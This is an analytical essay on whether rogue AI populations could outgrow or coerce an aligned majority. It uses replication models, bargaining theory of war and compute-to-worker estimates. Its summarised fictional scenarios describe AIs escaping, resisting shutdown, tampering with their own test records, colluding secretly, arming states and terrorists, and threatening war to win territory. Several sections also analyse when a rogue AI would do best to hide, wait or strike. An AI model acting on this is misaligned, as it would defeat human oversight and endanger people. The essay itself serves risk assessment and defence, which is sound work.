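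*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *k* is a constant, and the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. A side that is nine times as large therefore grows nine times as fast. Suppose two sides start with 90 and 10 units of compute, and the larger one initially grows by 9 percent a month. The smaller one then grows by 1 percent a month. After ten months they have 900 and about 11 units, and the ratio has gone from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. (The equation gives infinite output a month later, so it can hold only for a while.)

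This kind of growth favours a majority, which can benefit without attacking anyone. Forethought argues that any country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the others if it stopped trading with them. Members of an aligned majority could likewise trade among themselves and refuse to sell chips to a rogue AI. They would have to stay united, though, because after 51 people out of 100 have outgrown the other 49, 26 of those 51 could do the same to the other 25.

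Forethought takes most seriously the objection that those who are behind can copy what the leader worked hard to discover. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, since companies want to sell their technology. A rogue AI would be well placed to copy, because it could rent the majority's servers and use the majority's software. RAND, a US research organisation, leaves open whether an early lead in highly capable AI would last or erode as rivals invest and imitate. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to greatly accelerate growth.

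A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in using AI to improve AI, and if the others didn't attack or blockade it. A rogue AI would usually meet neither condition, since its developer would probably have a model at least as good and would be trying to shut it down.

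Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that makes every chip as effective as a hundred. The side that finds it first could use it to find all the other such advances. If each side's chance of being first equals its share of research compute, a rogue AI with 0.1 percent of that compute has a one in a thousand chance. A misaligned AI that does research in its developer's data centre has much better odds, because it can use the majority's chips.

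### Replication against removal

The growth of a small population depends partly on luck, which average growth rates leave out. Biologists account for it with a birth-and-death process. In this model, each running copy has some chance per day, *b*, of producing another copy and some chance per day, *d*, of being found and removed.

Let *q* be the chance that one copy's whole line of descendants eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is a removal with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), which ends the line. Otherwise it replicates, and then two separate lines both have to die out, which happens with probability *q*². So

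*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The solution *q* = *d*/*b* applies when *b* is greater than *d*. Otherwise *q* is 1, and the line is certain to die out.

| Replication rate divided by removal rate | Chance that a single foothold dies out | Chance that ten independent footholds all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
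| 4 | 25% | 0.0001% |

If copies replicate at twice the rate at which defenders remove them, a single foothold still dies out half the time, but ten independent ones all die out only about once in a thousand. Most footholds that die out do so early. If a copy lasts an average of one month before defenders remove it, a single foothold at the same two-to-one ratio has a 39 percent chance of dying out within one month and a 49 percent chance within three. Removing a foothold in its first days is therefore far more useful than removing one of many copies later.

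Containment depends on removing copies faster than they replicate, and clean-up is slow when the margin is narrow. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and each lasts a week on average before it is removed. If the replication rate is 90 percent of the removal rate, the expected population takes about 69 weeks to fall to one. If it is 50 percent, this takes about 14 weeks.

Removal also explains why this view's curve changes so abruptly. The population that starts with 0.1 percent of compute doubles every month if left alone. If defenders remove 29 percent of its copies a month, it doubles every two months and draws level in 28 months. At 40 percent, drawing level takes almost seven years. At 45 percent, its share of compute stops rising, and at 50 percent the population stops growing too. A small increase in the removal rate near the threshold can therefore have more effect than a large increase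 further from it.

### When the majority keeps adding to the problem

Even a good removal rate won't eliminate a rogue population if developers keep accidentally releasing misaligned systems. Suppose removals shrink the population by 10 percent a month, but 50 new copies escape every month. The population settles at 500 copies, whatever its starting size.

EleutherAI's model includes this kind of inflow, called leakage, but it covers the AI labour that developers use to build more AI rather than escaped copies. Cooperative work mostly produces more cooperative work, but some of its output is uncooperative. Uncooperative work reproduces itself just as well, and developers detect and fix part of it. In the central case, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent and settles there. It settles at the same level if it starts lower.

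Several changes would keep the share below 10 percent:

- leakage at half the estimated rate
- uncooperative work that reproduces about 30 percent less effectively than cooperative work
- about three times as much investment in monitoring
- fixing known problems about six times as fast

Faster fixing alone can't push the share below about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have noticed. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain inputs, the share stayed below the 10 percent safety threshold in 35 percent of the simulated futures.

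The 25 percent figure is probably too high for systems like today's because it assumes that all misbehaviour tends to pass itself on to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not yet true. If only a tenth of it does, the share ends at about 1.5 percent. But the model also assumes that uncooperative systems only evade detection and never sabotage the cooperative ones, so it becomes less reliable as the share of uncooperative systems grows. Several important inputs rest on weak evidence.

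### What could slow a growing population

In the 12-month example, the rogue population ends up with about three times the world's current compute. The rest of the world ends up with the same amount as the rogue population, so their combined total is twice what the trend in chip production would supply. Most of the rogue population's chips would therefore have to come from existing owners, who would have good reason to want them back.

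A more realistic rogue population would run out of chips it could reach. Suppose weak security or careless renting puts 2 percent of the world's chips within its reach, and its growth slows as it fills that space. Starting from 0.1 percent, it would reach 1 percent after about five months and then level off just below 2 percent. The aligned side would still have 49 times as much compute. Faster replication would bring the population to its ceiling sooner but wouldn't raise the ceiling. (How much compute a rogue AI could really obtain is a separate question.)

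Growth also makes a population easier to notice, because more copies mean more payments, network traffic and victims. METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't avoid human detection indefinitely, according to a Meetup notice for a talk on the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how Hugging Face detected a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July, largely with its own AI-based defences. But detection can come late. In September 2026, after a news report had exposed AI agents gathering on an abandoned German wiki, volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered unnoticed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

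A rogue AI could stay small to avoid attention, but its share of the world's compute would shrink. If the rest of the world's compute doubles every seven months, it grows by about 10 percent a month. A hidden AI that starts with a 0.1 percent share and grows by 5 percent a month would triple its compute in two years, but its share would fall to 0.03 percent. Hiding makes sense for an AI that needs a certain amount of compute for an attack, or that is waiting for an opportunity, but not for one that hopes to win by outgrowing everyone.

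Shared flaws endanger a rogue population of identical copies just as they endanger a majority of identical systems. If defenders find a method that removes 99 percent of the copies, a population that doubles monthly loses 6.6 months of growth. One such discovery every six months would be enough to stop the population from growing over time, but one a year would not. The one-in-a-thousand chance that ten footholds all die out also assumes that their fates are independent, and shared flaws make them dependent on each other. If there is a 20 percent chance that one discovery will remove every copy, the chance that all ten die out is at least 20 percent.

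Copying a model doesn't make it any smarter, and training a better one takes a lot of compute in one place. Suppose the aligned side's algorithms double in efficiency every six months while the rogue population's stay the same. A rogue population that starts with 0.1 percent of compute and doubles monthly then needs 14 months instead of 12 to match the aligned side in effective compute. A population that doubles every two months needs 52 months instead of 28.

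Alvin Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares four earlier fictional accounts of rogue AI. In the two where a rogue AI defeats humanity, it has a way to keep improving. One AI improves inside its developer's data centre while its escaped copies work with it from outside. The other takes over a billion devices and trains itself on them. In a third story, improvement needs so much compute that escaped AIs play only a minor part.

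### Rivals among the rogues

Slow growth makes a misaligned AI stronger but also gives other misaligned AIs time to appear, so a slow takeover may turn into a fight among many of them. If an AI wants all the world's resources for a single goal, any AI with a different goal threatens it as much as humans do. That includes the next version of the same product, if the developer has changed its goal.

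Suppose a misaligned AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity, and that chance doubles every year. The number of AIs that could win the final fight starts at one, the AI itself, and grows by half every year, with each equally likely to win. After 6.6 years the AI is sure to defeat humanity, but it is one of about 15 contenders, so its overall chance is about 7 percent. That is better than the 1 percent it would get by attacking immediately, so it waits. If instead its chance of defeating humanity grows by half every year and the number of contenders doubles, its overall chance falls to 0.75 percent after a year and keeps falling. It then does best to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly lose.

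If many AIs were in that position, people would see a series of failed attacks long before a successful one. Some AIs might expose others to win human trust or to get rid of a competitor. If one came close to winning, the rest would have reason to help humans stop it. The AIs could also join forces against humanity first, but if they all planned to destroy one another afterward, each would have a reason to strike its allies early.

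This is a good reason to doubt that a foothold could grow quietly for years, at least if misaligned AIs are common and their goals conflict. It is a weaker reason if their goals are compatible or they could agree to divide the world between them. It also doesn't apply to rivalry within a single foothold whose copies all have the same goals. Even a failed attack can kill many people.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

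The most detailed account of a growing rogue population is the *Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a variant of the scenario *AI 2027*. It begins in mid-2026, when a developer openly releases a model that can keep itself running without human help. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with money to get started.

By November 2026, there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. About 70 percent exist to earn money, many of them for the people who deployed them. They spend most of that money on more compute. Another 20 percent conduct cyberwarfare for states, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent want to cause destruction. Governments target the most harmful ones first, since removing every rogue AI would mean shutting down most data centres. That keeps the destructive group small but never eliminates it, because AIs from the other groups keep joining.

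In early 2027, a stronger model called Agent-2 leaks from cloud providers and from copies that outsiders have manipulated. It soon replaces most of the weaker rogue AIs, and the rogue population reaches about a million. New laws require cloud companies to check who their customers are, but many rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking or by paying or deceiving people. By mid-2027, the population is 1.7 million.

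The population grows tenfold in about five months, doubling roughly every six weeks, and then doesn't double again by the middle of the year. Ånestrand explained in a comment on the scenario that the population stays this low because Agent-2 is too large for more than a few million copies to find enough chips. The rogue AIs also lack the compute to improve themselves much. They can adjust their models and build better tools around them, but they stay well behind the leading companies.

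November 2026 has passed, and nobody seems to have found a self-funding population of close to 100,000. The timing was probably wrong, although this is weak evidence about whether such a population could grow later. Even in the scenario, the 1.7 million copies cause scams, cyberattacks and political turmoil but never come close to taking over.

The serious threat comes from one much more capable model. In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that its developer plans to replace it with a safer AI, and it escapes. It spreads across many computers and starts work on a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly building an aligned superintelligence and introducing secure hardware to cut rogue AIs off from compute. Agent-5 faces an opponent with far more resources, but neither side can be sure of surviving a war, so they negotiate, and Agent-5 receives territory in space.

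## The view that threats of destruction matter more than share

Christiano gives the example of a minority with 1 percent of the world's resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets an even split. The majority can't protect itself by copying its rival, because the majority has far more to lose. If the 99 percent believe the threat and can't stop the attack, they have to choose between keeping half and keeping nothing. How much a weak side can extract this way depends on how destructive a fight would be and whether the two sides can trust each other to keep a deal.

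### The bargaining model of war

Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars between countries. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so both sides would have done better to agree on the outcome beforehand, whatever it was. In his example, two people can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

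Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If the weaker side would win with probability *p*, it should accept anything above *p*(1 − *d*). The stronger side can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from a war, so it should concede at most

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The gap between the two limits is always *d*, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. With a 10 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 40 percent of the prize, the weaker side should settle for as little as 6 percent but might get as much as 46 percent. A minority with a 1 percent chance of winning could get an even split if war would destroy about half the prize.

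The more a war would destroy, the less the majority's compute matters. Suppose the majority has 90 percent of the compute, which gives it a 98.8 percent chance of winning in a contest with a decisiveness of 2. If war would destroy 40 percent of the prize, the majority should concede up to 41 percent of the prize to avoid war. Raising its share of compute to 99 percent lowers that limit only to 40 percent, while halving the destruction lowers it to 21 percent. Defences such as Buterin's air filters would therefore improve the majority's bargaining position more than extra chips would, unless the chips were used to build defences.

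### Why AIs and humans might not reach a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. He accepts that some deal would usually be better for both sides than war, but he sees several reasons they might not reach or keep one.

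Humans and an AI may disagree about who would win a war, because test scores don't translate into odds of winning, there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning and humans think they have a 95 percent chance. If war would destroy 10 percent of the prize, the AI wants at least 27 percent and the humans want at least 85.5 percent, so no split satisfies both. If war would destroy 40 percent, their minimum demands fall to 18 and 57 percent, which leaves 25 percent of the prize to bargain over.

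Goldstein also worries about shifts in power. AIs may grow stronger as developers use more compute, and they may gain some abilities suddenly or improve themselves. Humans would then have reason to doubt that an AI would keep an agreement it made when it was weaker. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several kinds of war, even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

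For example, suppose humans and an AI have one prize to divide this year and an equal one next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both. War destroys a fifth of the value, and humans currently have a 90 percent chance of winning, so attacking now gives them an expected 1.44 prizes. If they wait, they can get at most all of this year's prize plus whatever the AI is willing to leave them next year. This total is less than 1.44 if the AI's chance of winning rises above 70 percent by then. Humans would then do better to attack now, and an AI that expects this has reason to strike first.

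Some bargains would themselves shift power. If an AI agrees to let humans install an off switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so it may refuse even if humans offer a good deal in return. Powell adds that a side may choose war because guarding against its opponent forever would consume more resources than trying to eliminate it. A majority that has contained a rogue AI but not eliminated it could face that choice.

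If war breaks out, the two sides may struggle to limit it. Human armies often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these work because both sides have something similar to lose. That may not be true of a war with AIs, since they may have no civilians or cities, their data centres may be inside human cities, and germs can't hurt them.

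In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If they can't agree on limits, a war would destroy more, so a weak side can demand more to avoid one.

Goldstein's case is stronger on power shifts than on limits. Misaligned AIs would depend on chips and data centres, which humans could threaten to destroy if the AIs attacked cities. Goldstein mentions a version of this, a published "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He also suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities, giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, and granting them property rights so that they gain more from peace.

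### Three AIs divide up space

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a variant of *AI 2027* in which bargaining decides the outcome. In the variant, the leading company, OpenBrain, has two American rivals only a month behind. Its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down instead of allowing it, as it does in one ending of *AI 2027*.

By September 2027, Agent-4 has goals of its own and thinks OpenBrain may find out. If it escaped on its own, it would have little compute and no powerful allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. China's leading AI, which its developer later renames Deep-2, is also misaligned. The two AIs secretly combine into a group of hundreds of thousands of copies, and Agent-4 helps the Chinese AI become much more capable.

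In October, a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes a public outcry. Elaris Labs, one of OpenBrain's two rivals, absorbs the other, and the US president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and the results are unclear. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already sent some copies of itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud companies.

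The US government then transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3. Agent-4 can't match that, so it looks for governments to host it. In November it publishes its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) all over the internet and offers to help leaders in several dozen countries. The US offers to share 15 percent of its AI compute among countries that allow inspections of their data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. It gains control of drones and missiles in some of them, hacks into military software in others, and helps terrorist groups start making viruses.

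Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would weaken their position, because Elara-3 will soon be far more capable than they are. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 advises the US to make a deal, because the AIs behind these threats don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

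Agent-4 and Deep-2 now contact Elara-3 directly. They are willing to use all their weapons in a takeover attempt, but they would rather settle. The three AIs agree that Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the US and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of China's leaders. The White House accepts, but other governments learn only about a treaty to limit AI.

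Neither side trusts the other to keep the deal, so the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models, while intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared compute below 5 percent. Devices that let auditors check whether a server is training AI then replace these measures, and the data centres gradually come back online. The deal holds and humans eventually settle other galaxies, but they have permanently lost three quarters of space.

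### Is three quarters too much?

The 10 percent is the misaligned AIs' own estimate, and the scenario doesn't give a figure for how much a war would destroy. If the US and Elara-3 win whenever the takeover fails, their chance of winning is 90 percent. Powell's formula then gives these shares for the misaligned side:

| Value that war would destroy | Least the misaligned side should accept | Its share if both sides gain equally from peace | Most the majority should concede |
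|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8% | 18% | 28% |
| 40% | 6% | 26% | 46% |
| 60% | 4% | 34% | 64% |
| 72% | 3% | 39% | 75% |
| 90% | 1% | 46% | 91% |

These figures assume that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they value a 50 percent chance of everything the same as a guaranteed half. On that assumption, the majority should concede three quarters only if war would destroy about 72 percent of the value, and that deal would give the misaligned AIs nearly all the benefit of avoiding war. If both sides gained equally from peace, the misaligned AIs would never get more than half, however destructive the war.

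The result also depends on what humans value. The deal leaves them Earth, which Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't much want. If humans care about Earth as much as about all of space, giving up three quarters of space loses them 37.5 percent of the total value, and the deal makes sense if war would destroy at least about 31 percent. But if they care mostly about the distant future, a war on Earth might destroy very little of what they value. Even if it killed half of humanity, the survivors' descendants could still settle other galaxies. For war to destroy 72 percent of what these humans value, it would have to carry a serious risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, even if the aligned side won.

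AI Futures Project gives a different reason for the generous terms. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction that war would bring and, like the humans it represents, is risk-averse. It would rather take a small share of space than risk losing everything. Fearon also notes that risk aversion widens the bargaining range.

But a moderate amount of risk aversion barely changes the result. Suppose the value of space to humans grows with the square root of their share, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. War would still have to destroy about 69 percent of space to justify the deal. If a quarter is worth at least 90 percent as much as the whole, humans should take the deal even if war would destroy nothing. Valuing a quarter that highly isn't absurd, since it is more space than anyone alive could use, but the deal then depends on people caring very little about the other three quarters.

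Risk aversion also doesn't explain why Elara-3 couldn't get better terms. A risk-neutral AI with a 10 percent chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of space to a war. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 threatened to reject that offer, they would be threatening to act against their own interests.

### Refusing to reward threats

The majority could refuse to concede more because of a threat. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a bargaining rule along these lines. If talks fail, each side does whatever is best for itself at that point, rather than whatever would hurt the other side most. If they succeed, the two sides equally split the gains over that outcome. In Christiano's example, the minority's fallback is to destroy everything. Both sides would get nothing if talks failed, so an equal split of the gains gives the minority half. Under the proposed rule, a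 minority that would do better by peacefully keeping its 1 percent gets nothing extra for threatening to destroy the rest.

The rule offers less protection if fighting really is the weaker side's best option. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect to become powerless if they wait, so war may be their best alternative to a deal. If war would destroy 40 percent of the value, the rule would give them 26 percent, which is much less than three quarters but still well above their chance of winning.

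Fearon points out that states sometimes fight a war to discourage others from making demands later. A majority that expects to face more misaligned AIs has the same reason to refuse such demands. If a second group of AIs got the same fraction of what remained, humans would be left with about 6 percent of space. But refusing is dangerous if the other side has also committed to not backing down.

Threats also have to be credible. A minority has good reason not to carry out a threat that would destroy its 1 percent if it can otherwise keep that share safely. It has much less to lose if it expects to be deleted, so the majority may be safer letting weak rivals keep something they value.

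The weaker side must also show that it can do the damage. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's scenario noted that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove to Elara-3 that they had weapons they were trying to hide. Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but telling Russia how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

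The same reader asked why other countries would sign the treaty without knowing about Consensus-1, and why they wouldn't be suspicious when the US gave up its advantage. In the scenario, they sign partly because Agent-4 and Deep-2 can easily deceive them and partly because the main alternative is war.

The scenario's author, identified only as Steven, thinks the deal could plausibly collapse instead, followed by a takeover attempt by the misaligned AIs and then a world war. He chose the ending where the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises. He suggests that the US might instead have kept racing and "won everything".

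## How much work and speed a share of compute buys

In AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 turns to threats because it can't match a rival with enough chips for more than 300,000 automated researchers. The scenario treats chips as workers, and most of the arithmetic for the six views similarly treats units of compute as fighters. The views first disagree about whether this is fair. A share of compute is a reasonable measure of strength if both sides get equally good work from each chip, but not if one side's workers are much faster or more capable.

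### From chips to workers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long on average. To produce a token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the internal numbers the model uses for that token, and in many large models they are only a few percent of the total. The number of AI workers that a set of chips can run at once is therefore

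workers = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per worker)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that goes into useful work. Suppose 1,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 20 percent utilisation. Together they do 2 × 10^17 useful operations a second. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and each worker produces 50 tokens a second, then at two operations per parameter per token, each worker needs 10^13 operations a second. The chips can therefore run 20,000 workers, or 20 per chip. By the same arithmetic, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on one mathematics problem would have needed about 500 H100s.

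Some published figures for these inputs in 2026 are close to those in the example, and others are far from them. Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 104 billion active parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Amazon's Ergo seems to have about 55 billion, judging by its label in the model gallery accompanying Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Anthropic doesn't publish the figure for its models, but Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses about 450 billion for its Opus 4 models and a utilisation of perhaps 30 to 40 percent.

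| Change to the example | Workers on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| None | 20,000 |
| Model the size of Kimi K3 (104 billion active parameters) | 19,000 |
| Model the size of Ergo (55 billion) | 36,000 |
| Model of Nesov's guessed size for Opus 4 (450 billion) | 4,400 |
| Utilisation of 40 percent | 40,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed | 40,000 |
| 10 tokens a second per worker | 100,000 |
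| 500 tokens a second per worker | 2,000 |

If both sides run the same model in the same way, a 9 to 1 lead in chips gives a 9 to 1 lead in workers. But a rogue AI on scattered servers might get much less out of each chip. If it manages 10 percent utilisation and the aligned side manages 40 percent, the aligned side's 9 to 1 lead in chips becomes a 36 to 1 lead in workers. The rogue AI could make up for this by running a smaller, less capable model.

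### Memory and batching

The formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip can run out of memory first. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Storing them at 16 bits each takes 5.56 terabytes, which 华尔街见闻 says requires just over 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model card for a later version, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 8-bit precision, which would lower the minimum to about 35 chips. A rogue AI with 20 H100s couldn't fit the model in their memory at either precision, although the formula gives it 400 workers.

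Each worker also needs memory for its own notes on the task so far. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory, and one copy of Kimi K3's parameters leaves about 74 terabytes free. If each worker's notes take 10 gigabytes, that is enough for about 7,400 workers rather than 19,000.

Workers can share one copy of the parameters because the chips process the workers in batches. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte of memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations for each worker, so about 300 workers have to share each read of a parameter to keep the chip busy. A worker running alone would leave the chip idle more than 99 percent of the time.

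Models like Kimi K3 need even larger batches. Kimi K3 has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token through about 16 of them. On average each expert serves one worker in 56, so it takes roughly 17,000 workers to keep all the experts fully used. A company with millions of customers can fill batches that large, but a foothold of 50 chips can't. The foothold therefore gets fewer workers per chip, which makes the majority's lead in workers larger than its lead in compute.

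Chips that split a model between them also have to exchange data constantly, and the more chips the model is spread over, the more data they have to exchange. A thousand hacked machines in different offices are therefore much less useful than a thousand chips in one building.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

The example's 1,000 chips produce a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 workers at 50 tokens a second. At the same utilisation, they could instead run 2,000 workers at 500 tokens a second, but faster workers need smaller batches, which usually lower utilisation. If running ten times as fast cuts utilisation from 20 percent to 5, the chips can run only 500 of the faster workers.

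The slow workers produce four times as much text in total, which makes them the better choice for some jobs. If the aligned side has to check a million servers for rogue copies, its workers can divide up the list, and the 20,000 slow ones will finish in a quarter of the time the fast ones would need.

Other jobs contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. Suppose a tenth of a job must happen in sequence, and any number of workers can share the rest. Ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one copy, 100 copies 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 copies 9.9 times as fast. A single copy running ten times as fast would finish sooner than the 1,000 copies. On this job, the 500 fast workers finish almost ten times as fast as the 20,000 slow ones.

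Speed therefore matters most in a race. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack that takes ten days to prepare beat a defender who was eight days behind and needed four more days. If the defender ran its workers four times as fast, the defence would take one day and be ready on day nine. Extra copies would help only with the parts of the work they could share. (Neither speed nor number helps while the defender waits for a hardware delivery or a court order.)

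In a massed fight under Lanchester's square law, by contrast, extra copies are worth more than extra speed.

### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

A large team of AIs achieves less than its size suggests, partly because some steps must happen in order and partly because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem, 100 copies have a 63 percent chance and 1,000 are almost sure to solve it. But if the problem requires an idea the model lacks, all 1,000 fail. *AI 2027* allows for some loss of this kind when it equates 200,000 copies of one model with 50,000 top human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed.

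Workers also need other resources. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Experiment compute is the chips used to test the researchers' ideas. Without more of them, 1,000 times as many researchers make progress only about 45 times as fast, and a 9 to 1 lead in researchers produces only a 3.3 to 1 lead in progress.

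But the exponents add up to one, so a side with nine times as many researchers and nine times as many chips for experiments progresses nine times as fast. In this model, a side's share of total compute is a fair measure of its research strength, as long as each side divides its chips sensibly between running AI researchers and running experiments. Counting copies of the AI is not a fair measure, because it leaves out the chips used for experiments. The equation describes AI research, and nobody seems to have estimated similar exponents for hacking or persuasion.

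### Karnofsky's population argument

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument from numbers in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He argued that AIs of roughly human ability could be enough to take over, because there could be so many of them. Many other accounts of AI takeover assume an AI far more intelligent than any human.

He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their population might reach billions.

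Figures from 2026 give a much smaller starting population. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A worker with 100 billion active parameters running at 50 tokens a second uses about 3.2 × 10^20 operations a year. So 10^26 operations would run about 317,000 such workers for a year, or about 70,000 if the model has 450 billion active parameters.

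The first of those figures is about a thousandth of Karnofsky's. Running each worker takes a tenth of the compute he assumed, but the training run is ten thousand times smaller.

A company's whole stock of chips can run far more workers than that. At 20 workers per chip, a million H100s would run 20 million. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company could run about a million copies at roughly 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. If people think at ten tokens a second, each copy would run at 500 tokens a second, and by the formula the million copies would need about 500,000 H100s.

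Actual traffic offers a rough check. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Writing that many tokens would take about nine million AI workers, each producing 50 tokens a second nonstop. The true number of workers is surely much lower, because the total presumably includes text that the models only read, which takes them far less time.

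Most chips aren't available for such work at any given moment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for research on more capable models and 19 percent for serving customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. If only the 19 percent ran workers, a million chips would support 3.8 million workers. The company could move chips between uses in an emergency, but it would have to stop something else.

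Karnofsky argued that AIs could outnumber the people who oppose them. He assumed that AIs around the world, including many that humans were trying to use for help, would coordinate against humanity, so his argument doesn't cover the case where most AIs are on the people's side. If 90 percent of equally capable copies work for humans instead, humans have nine AI workers for every one that opposes them.

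### What a lead in algorithms is worth

Two sides with the same number of workers can differ in how capable those workers are. A side with better training methods gets a more capable model from the same chips, and effective compute is meant to capture this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the results of many different tests on a single scale to compare models from different years. It then separates the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. By Epoch AI's account of the work, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

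At that rate, a three-month lead is equivalent to having 6^0.25, or about 1.6, times the compute. If the aligned side has nine times as much compute, its advantage is 14 to 1 when it is three months ahead and 5.8 to 1 when it is three months behind. The misaligned side would need a lead of about 15 months to cancel a 9 to 1 disadvantage.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. An older estimate was threefold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold rate for models from 2023 to 2025. This range is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

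| Yearly gain in efficiency | 9:1 if the aligned side is three months ahead | 9:1 if it is three months behind | 9:1 if it is six months behind | Lead that cancels 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12:1 | 6.8:1 | 5.2:1 | 24 months |
| 6 times | 14:1 | 5.8:1 | 3.7:1 | 15 months |
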